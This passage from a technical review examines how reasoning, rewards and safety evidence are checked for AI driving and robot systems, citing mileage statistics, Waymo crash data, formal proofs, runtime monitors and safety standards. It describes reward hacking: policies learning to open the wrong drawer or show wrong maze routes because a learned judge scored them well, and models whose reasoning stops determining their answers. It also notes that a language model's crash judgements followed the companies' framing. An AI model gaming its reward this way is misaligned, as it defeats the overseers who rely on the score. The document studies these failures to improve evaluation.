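A developer might avoid arguments about reasons by rewarding only the outcome, hoping that better outcomes will require better reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 kinds of text problem in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write out its reasoning and then answer, basing the reward only on the answer.

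To find out whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the text off after each token and made the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of its final answer after the first *k* of *T* tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. A model whose answer is fixed before it writes anything therefore scores 0. The researchers also measured sufficiency, which is how often another model gives the same answer whether it sees the reasoning alone or the reasoning with the question.

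Causal importance fell during training in 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell in 17. Both rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well.

Yu and colleagues tested only a small model on text problems, and they found two remedies. Training first on a few good worked solutions raised both measures, and so did adding the measures to the reward, without reducing accuracy. The result therefore doesn't show that outcome training always produces empty reasoning.

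For a car, though, the remedies address only part of the problem. They encourage a model to use its reasoning and state it clearly, but not to describe the scene correctly. If a model brakes because it has written about a pedestrian who isn't there, both measures could be high, because the text determines the action and anyone could infer one from the other. Rewarding good outcomes may not correct the error either, since braking for an imaginary pedestrian usually ends safely, whereas a false step in a mathematics problem usually leads to a wrong answer and no reward.

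Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) report a similar result with images in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*. They trained a model to mark the objects in its reasoning with points on the picture. When they rewarded only the final answer, the points rapidly became less accurate.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a verifier's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on it can lower the true reward.

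The clearest cases of a verifier rewarding failure are easy to detect if someone measures the true result. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model scored a simulated robot on an assembly task. The score rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, when used to reward robots, fail mainly by giving high scores to failed attempts.

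Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured a case that is much easier to miss, in which a robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained policies in simulation with several rewards, including Robometer, a learned judge that estimates from eight video frames whether the robot has succeeded. They tested some of the policies on a real arm. The table gives shares of all attempts.

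| Reward | Succeeded, simulation | Opened wrong drawer and failed, simulation | Succeeded, real arm | Opened wrong drawer and failed, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| True completion, from the simulator | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
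| Robometer with other objects put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the rise in wrong-drawer failures. Testing Robometer before training would not have helped much either. Its AUC was 0.85 for telling successes from failures in general, but only 0.54, close to chance, for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures. The overall AUC was high because most of the starting policy's failures were attempts that achieved little, which were easy to recognise.

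The robot learned to open the wrong drawer even though the judge scored successes at least as highly. With a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the ideal result of training is

$$\text{new share}\propto\text{old share}\times e^{\text{score}/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 17% of attempts succeed and score 0.7, 14% open the wrong drawer and score 0.6, and the other 69% score 0.1. With $\beta=0.5$, the shares become 35%, 23% and 42%. The wrong drawer gains because it scores far better than the attempts it replaces.

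This explanation also suggests an answer to the objection that developers can repair a reward before it does harm. The calculation needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could make it before training. In a block-stacking task with three arrangements, they predicted which one would lead the robot to stack the wrong block more often. Training raised that error from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they predicted and did not increase it in the other two. Their repair for the drawer task, in the last row of the table, redraws the video with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward.

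But someone first has to think of a failure such as the wrong drawer, or at least sort the failures into useful groups. The repair also relies on a simulator that can redraw the scene and an instruction that names the relevant object. "Drive to the station", for example, doesn't mention the cyclists on the way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a hand-written reward using people's preferences between examples of behaviour. This is more flexible, but someone still has to recognise the bad behaviour.

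In driving research, the reward and the test are often nearly the same. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reran Alibaba's Qwen-Drive and found that reinforcement learning had raised its PDMS from 87.9 to 90.5. The training reward included progress, time to collision and comfort, which are also parts of PDMS. The planner may well have improved, but PDMS ignores traffic lights, so the planner could have become worse at stopping for them without its score falling.

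### What existing training rewards leave unchecked

*Alpamayo-R1* describes the most careful process for producing reference explanations. Its Chain of Causation dataset has 700,000 video segments, each centred on a driving decision. Human annotators first watch the two seconds before the decision and list whatever might affect it. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the driver's action from a fixed list and explain it using the factors they have already listed, so they cannot cite an event that had not yet happened. People verified roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the rest. Those models received the future video and path along with the past, and the only safeguard was an instruction to look for causes in the past. Huang and colleagues found that a teacher model invented reasons more often when it was shown the future path, so the automatic labels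 may contain some of the same errors.

Training then combines the reasoning grade and consistency check described earlier with a reward for paths that stay close to the human driver's, avoid collisions and move smoothly. For the consistency check, a program converts the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and both speed and steering must match the text. If the reference leaves out a cyclist, however, the model gets no extra reward for mentioning one. The combined reward also doesn't show whether the text determined the path.

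*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relied only on agreement between a model's declared action and its path. The 8-billion-parameter model, which drives through roadworks, writes its reasoning, declares one of five steering actions and outputs a path. The reward is 1 if the action matches the path's average curvature, ½ if only the direction matches and 0 otherwise. Agreement rose from 80.2% to 100%, the share of paths that hit an obstacle fell from 11.5% to 7.0%, and ADE, measured here in pixels, fell from 11.01 to 10.68.

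Surprisingly, this reward improved the paths, even though a model could earn full marks by declaring "go straight" and driving straight in every scene. This may not have happened because the model started from a policy that could already drive fairly well and trained for only one pass through the data. The program also averages the curvature, so if a car steers left around some cones and then back to the right, the two turns largely cancel, and the program may classify this typical roadworks manoeuvre as going straight. The reward doesn't depend on speed or on the reasoning itself, so a car that drives straight past a worker without slowing can still score 1.

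Tan and colleagues do check part of the reasoning. Their verifier, Argos, takes each object the model names, has a detector find an object of that name and has a second tool trace its mask. The grounding reward is the share of the model's points that fall inside their masks. With $G$ as that share and $Q$ as a judge's score for how well the reasoning supports the answer, a response to a question with a right-or-wrong answer earns

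$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\\[2pt] \dfrac{1+G+0.1\,Q}{2.1} & \text{if the answer is right}\end{cases}$$

A model therefore can't make up for a wrong answer with well-placed points. But the detector searches for whatever the model has named, so if both mistake a lamp post for a pedestrian, the point counts as correct. The model can also name one easy object and leave out the rest, because the reward checks only the points the model gives. In a small experiment on eight benchmarks, removing the grounding reward raised some scores and lowered others, by at most 1.1 points.

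Checking against exact answers avoids many of these problems. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to show a ball moving through a maze. When Qwen2.5-VL judged the videos, the generator learned to show the ball moving smoothly along wrong routes. They replaced the judge with a program that tracks the ball and compares its route with the known solution. Part of the reward is the share of steps completed before the first mistake, so a ball that goes wrong on the fourth of ten steps gets 0.3. Another part penalises changes to the maze, because the generator could otherwise remove a wall. The share of exactly correct solutions rose from 65.3% to 94.4% on 3D mazes but fell from 56.9% to 47.9% on irregular ones.

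Liu and colleagues limit the method to tasks where success can be strictly defined. They also call their reward for robot navigation verifiable, but it has no solution to compare the generated video with. It measures how closely the video resembles one recorded by a person steering a robot to the goal, so another good route would lose points.

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to provide a reward that works on ordinary driving video. Its 1-billion-parameter judge scores a path from the front camera image, the car's motion and the navigation instruction. In the training data, a simulator labelled collisions, road departures and progress, while a larger vision-language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, labelled red-light violations and crossings of solid lines. The judge was right about collisions in 80.6% of test cases and about leaving the road in 81.2%, well ahead of larger models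 without this training. Its 97.6% accuracy on legality is less informative because the test labels may also have come from Qwen3.5, as the paper's description suggests, in which case a red light that both models missed would count as a correct judgement.

This judge is wrong about one collision in five, but using it as the reward still raised the PDMS of three driving policies by 1.2 to 1.6 points. For the policy built on the 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3, the collision score stayed at 97.5 and the time-to-collision score fell from 93.0 to 92.8, so the gain came from making more progress and staying on the road.

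### The comparison with a mathematical proof

A small computer program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, because every step must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. It doesn't matter how the proof was found or how persuasive it sounds. A model trained against such a checker can succeed only by producing valid proofs, unless the program has a bug or someone has stated the theorem wrongly.

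A program can check some driving reasoning this way. In the original crosswalk example, it can confirm from the car's speed and braking that the car stops after 25 metres, short of the crosswalk 30 metres away. It can also check whether the car follows the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, once people have agreed on the assumptions about how other road users will behave.

A proof begins from axioms and assumptions that the checker receives in full and doesn't need to compare with the world. Reasoning about a street has no such starting point because it relies on measurements, such as the 30 metres in the braking calculation. If the crosswalk is really 24 metres away, every step of the calculation is still valid, but the car stops on the crosswalk. Marsili and Gkioxari make a similar contrast between mathematical tools such as calculators, which they describe as error-free, and the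 object detectors that spatial reasoning depends on.

A verifier also has no complete list of the relevant facts about a street. Adding a true statement to a valid proof never makes its conclusion false, but one more fact can show that a driving decision is dangerous. A car's reasoning might correctly establish that a parked van blocks part of the lane, that the lane to the right is free of cars and that there is enough room to move over. If the reasoning leaves out a cyclist in that space, a verifier could approve every step and the car could still hit the cyclist.

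## From test results to a claim that a system is safe

Human drivers in the United States cover roughly 90 million miles for every road death. A policy that completed every Bench2Drive route without a collision would have driven a tiny fraction of that distance, all of it in a simulator. To claim that a car is safe, a developer therefore needs other kinds of evidence and an argument that connects them.

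### How many miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a driverless car would have to travel to show that it causes fewer deaths than people do. Human drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has exactly that rate, its chance of getting through one mile without a death is $1-1.09\times10^{-8}$, and its chance of getting through *n* miles is that number to the power *n*. We want *n* to be so large that such a car would have a clean record only 5% of the time:

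$$(1-1.09\times10^{-8})^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million}$$

Driving 275 million miles without a death shows at 95% confidence that a car's true rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the earlier US rate used as the target. A car with exactly that rate would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and a more dangerous car would have a smaller chance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10, so the target has barely changed.

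This is the best case, in which no one dies. With one death, the same test requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, requires enough driving to record about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

The calculation ignores everything known about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would build such a car without good reasons to expect it to be safe, and that the miles driven should add to those reasons. Suppose two engineers think a car causes either a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers do or twice as many. After 100 million miles without a death, an engineer who was 90% sure of the lower rate at the start should be almost 99% sure, while one who was 50% sure should be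 89% sure. So fewer miles can be enough, but only for someone who already had strong evidence. The post accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### The driverless record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. But Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counted two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told him that this rate was worse than the average American driver's, which is about one death per 80 million miles.

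Two events are too few to support that comparison. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which includes rates far below and far above the human one. The national figure also divides deaths by the miles all vehicles drive, while Raifman's figure divides crashes involving Waymo by Waymo's miles alone, which makes Waymo look worse. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, the first method gives one crash in 200 miles, and the second gives each car one crash in 100. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles.

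Injuries are common enough to compare now. These are Waymo's figures through June 2026, in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly one in three injury crashes that people never report.

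The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, dealt with unreported crashes differently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than people in the same areas. The driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives results by city, which range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall comparison is based on 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles.

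Critics point out that a robotaxi often has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect across all companies that report to the government. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar human ones. When Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did.

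Jang's study also shows a risk of using automatic judges. It used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to work out what had happened in crashes from the companies' own accounts. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model reached the same conclusion in only seven, although its instructions were to go by the contact alone. Its answers apparently followed the companies' framing of the crashes.

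Another objection, from Koopman, is that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, because the update could make the cars more dangerous overnight. Waymo pools all its miles and answers that dividing them would leave too few in each group for a reliable result. Both points are correct, so crash statistics can't establish that a new version is safe until it has driven many miles.

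Still, Zipper's headline went too far. Waymo and IIHS used different methods and both found far fewer injury crashes on the streets studied, although both relied on Waymo's count of its own miles. But the result doesn't extend to freeways, and crash rates leave out bad decisions that happen to end well, like driving fast past the parked van. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Six days later, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt, so the incidents don't count toward the crash rate. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June over the same kind of mistake (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction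 zones*).

### Proving that the car will yield

Formal verification aims to cover every case instead of counting outcomes. It needs a precisely stated property, a mathematical model of the system, and a proof that the model can never violate the property.

Engineers often state such properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Let *p* mean that a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, *s* that the car can still stop short of it, and *c* that the car is on it. A rule for yielding is

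$$\mathbf{G}\big(p\land s\rightarrow(\lnot c\ \mathbf{W}\ \lnot p)\big)$$

**G** means "at every moment" and **W** means "until, or else forever". In words, the formula is "At every moment, if a pedestrian is on the crosswalk and the car can still stop short of it, the car stays off the crosswalk until the pedestrian has left." The condition *s* is needed because no car can yield to someone who steps out a metre in front of it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety limits a car's duties in a similar way. A car that never moves also satisfies the formula, so a full specification needs a second property that requires progress.

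For the model, let the car be at distance *d* from the crosswalk, moving at speed *v*. Its controller brakes at a constant rate *b* whenever there is a pedestrian, and stays stopped until the crosswalk is clear. Braking to a stop takes a distance of $v^2/2b$, so *s* is true when the margin

$$m=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

is zero or more. While the car brakes, *d* shrinks at rate *v* and *v* shrinks at rate *b*, so

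$$\frac{dm}{dt}=-v-\frac{v\,(-b)}{b}=0$$

The margin stays the same while the car brakes. When the car stops, *v* is zero and *d* equals *m*, which was not negative, so the car has not reached the crosswalk. In the original example, the car is 30 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The margin is 30 − 25 = 5 metres, so the car stops 5 metres before the crosswalk. The proof covers every combination of speed, distance and braking rate, which no set of test drives could do.

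However, a real controller doesn't receive *p*. It receives $\hat p$, a neural network's report that there is a pedestrian. The proof therefore needs another premise:

$$\mathbf{G}(p\rightarrow\hat p)$$

The proof assumes that the network reports a pedestrian whenever one is on the crosswalk. If the network classifies the pedestrian as a lamp post, that assumption fails, and the car drives on even though the controller has followed its rule. The proof therefore shows only that the car yields to pedestrians the network has recognised.

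A report that comes too late can be as bad as no report. At 10 metres per second, the car uses up the 5-metre margin in half a second. If the network takes one second to report, the car has 20 metres left but needs 25 to stop at this braking rate, so it reaches the crosswalk at about 16 km/h.

Some networks can be verified too, in the sense that a program can prove that small changes to the pixels will not change the output. But nobody can state the missing premise in terms such a program could check, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap between goals such as "do not harm humans", which are too vague to formalise, and individual pixels, which carry no meaning. The paper is a research agenda from June 2026 that grew out of discussions at an AI conference, and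 it proposes methods without testing them.

To bridge the gap, they suggest an intermediate description of the scene, such as a list of objects and their relationships, and a separate guarantee for each component. At the crosswalk, the perception system would be guaranteed to report any pedestrian within half a second, and the braking controller would be guaranteed to stop the car if that holds. This makes the unproven premise about perception explicit, but only testing can support that premise. By the same formula as for deaths, the network would have to detect about 30,000 pedestrians without a miss to show at 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. Those pedestrians would also have to be typical of the ones the car will meet.

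Whether tests are typical depends on their coverage. Zheng and colleagues want testers to measure coverage by the objects, positions and interactions in the scenes. Some software testers instead measure how much of a neural network their tests activate, but this is only weakly related to how many faults the tests find.

### Monitors and fallbacks

Zheng and colleagues also call for checks during operation, since the assumptions behind tests and proofs can fail on the road. A runtime monitor tests a condition many times a second and hands control to a simpler system when the condition fails. VLN-SAFE includes a small example, a guard that cancels a robot's step when an obstacle is too close.

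At the crosswalk, a learned policy could drive while a monitor recalculated the margin every tenth of a second. The monitor must brake while the car can still stop, so each time it checks whether the car could stop if braking began one cycle later. At 10 metres per second, the car travels one metre per cycle, so if a pedestrian has been reported and the margin is less than a metre, the monitor overrides the policy and brakes. The guarantee depends only on the monitor, the brakes and the report of the pedestrian, so it holds even if the policy is too complicated to verify.

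That last dependence is the main weakness. If the policy and the monitor use the same network and that network misses the pedestrian, neither will brake. A separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, makes a shared failure less likely but not impossible. A monitor also checks only the conditions someone has written down. A monitor that calculates stopping distances, for example, would not have kept a car from passing a school bus, because the road ahead was clear.

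The fallback can also do harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. As Zipper recounts, the robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian with it. Pulling over is a sensible response to most collisions, but not when someone is under the car. Stopping isn't always safe either. When a power cut turned off San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars froze and blocked major junctions. Zheng and colleagues list other fallbacks, such as restricting where the system may operate or asking a person for help, but each takes time that a car may not have.

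### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each can be supported by evidence. For the crosswalk, the main claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians on mapped city streets with a limit of 50 km/h. Part of the argument could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
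|---|---|---|
| The car recognises people on a crosswalk within half a second | Tests on recorded and staged crossings | A kind of pedestrian missing from the tests |
| If it recognises them in time, it stops | The braking proof and tests on a track | A wet road that weakens the brakes |
| If the policy doesn't brake, the monitor does | Tests with deliberate faults | A camera failure that affects both |
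| The car is as safe on the road as in the tests | Crash and near-miss records | A software update |

The last column is the most useful because it shows where one piece of evidence depends on another. The braking proof, for example, is useless without the recognition tests. But even a well-organized argument can leave out a hazard. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough to release and crash statistics to check that process afterwards, but its cars still drove past school buses and into roadworks.

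UL 4600, a standard first published in the US in 2020, requires a safety case. It lists hazards and topics that the safety case must address, but it lets developers choose the technology and sets no required test mileage. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm that systems cause when nothing has broken, such as when a network misses a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Developers must look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from the ones they find, and argue that the risk from those they haven't found is acceptably low.

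Government rules combine tests, audits and general aims. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It requires tests, including one where another car cuts in, and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

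None of these four texts requires a reasoning trace, or a test of whether a trace determines how the system moves. UL 4600 comes closest, because it calls for evidence about machine-learned components, including their training data. A developer could still cite reasoning traces in a safety case, for instance by claiming that engineers use them to find the cause of every near miss. An assessor should then ask for edit tests like those of the KAIST researchers.

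California's condition for lifting the freeway restrictions is also about behaviour. Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A car that described traffic cones accurately but then drove between them would not meet that condition.
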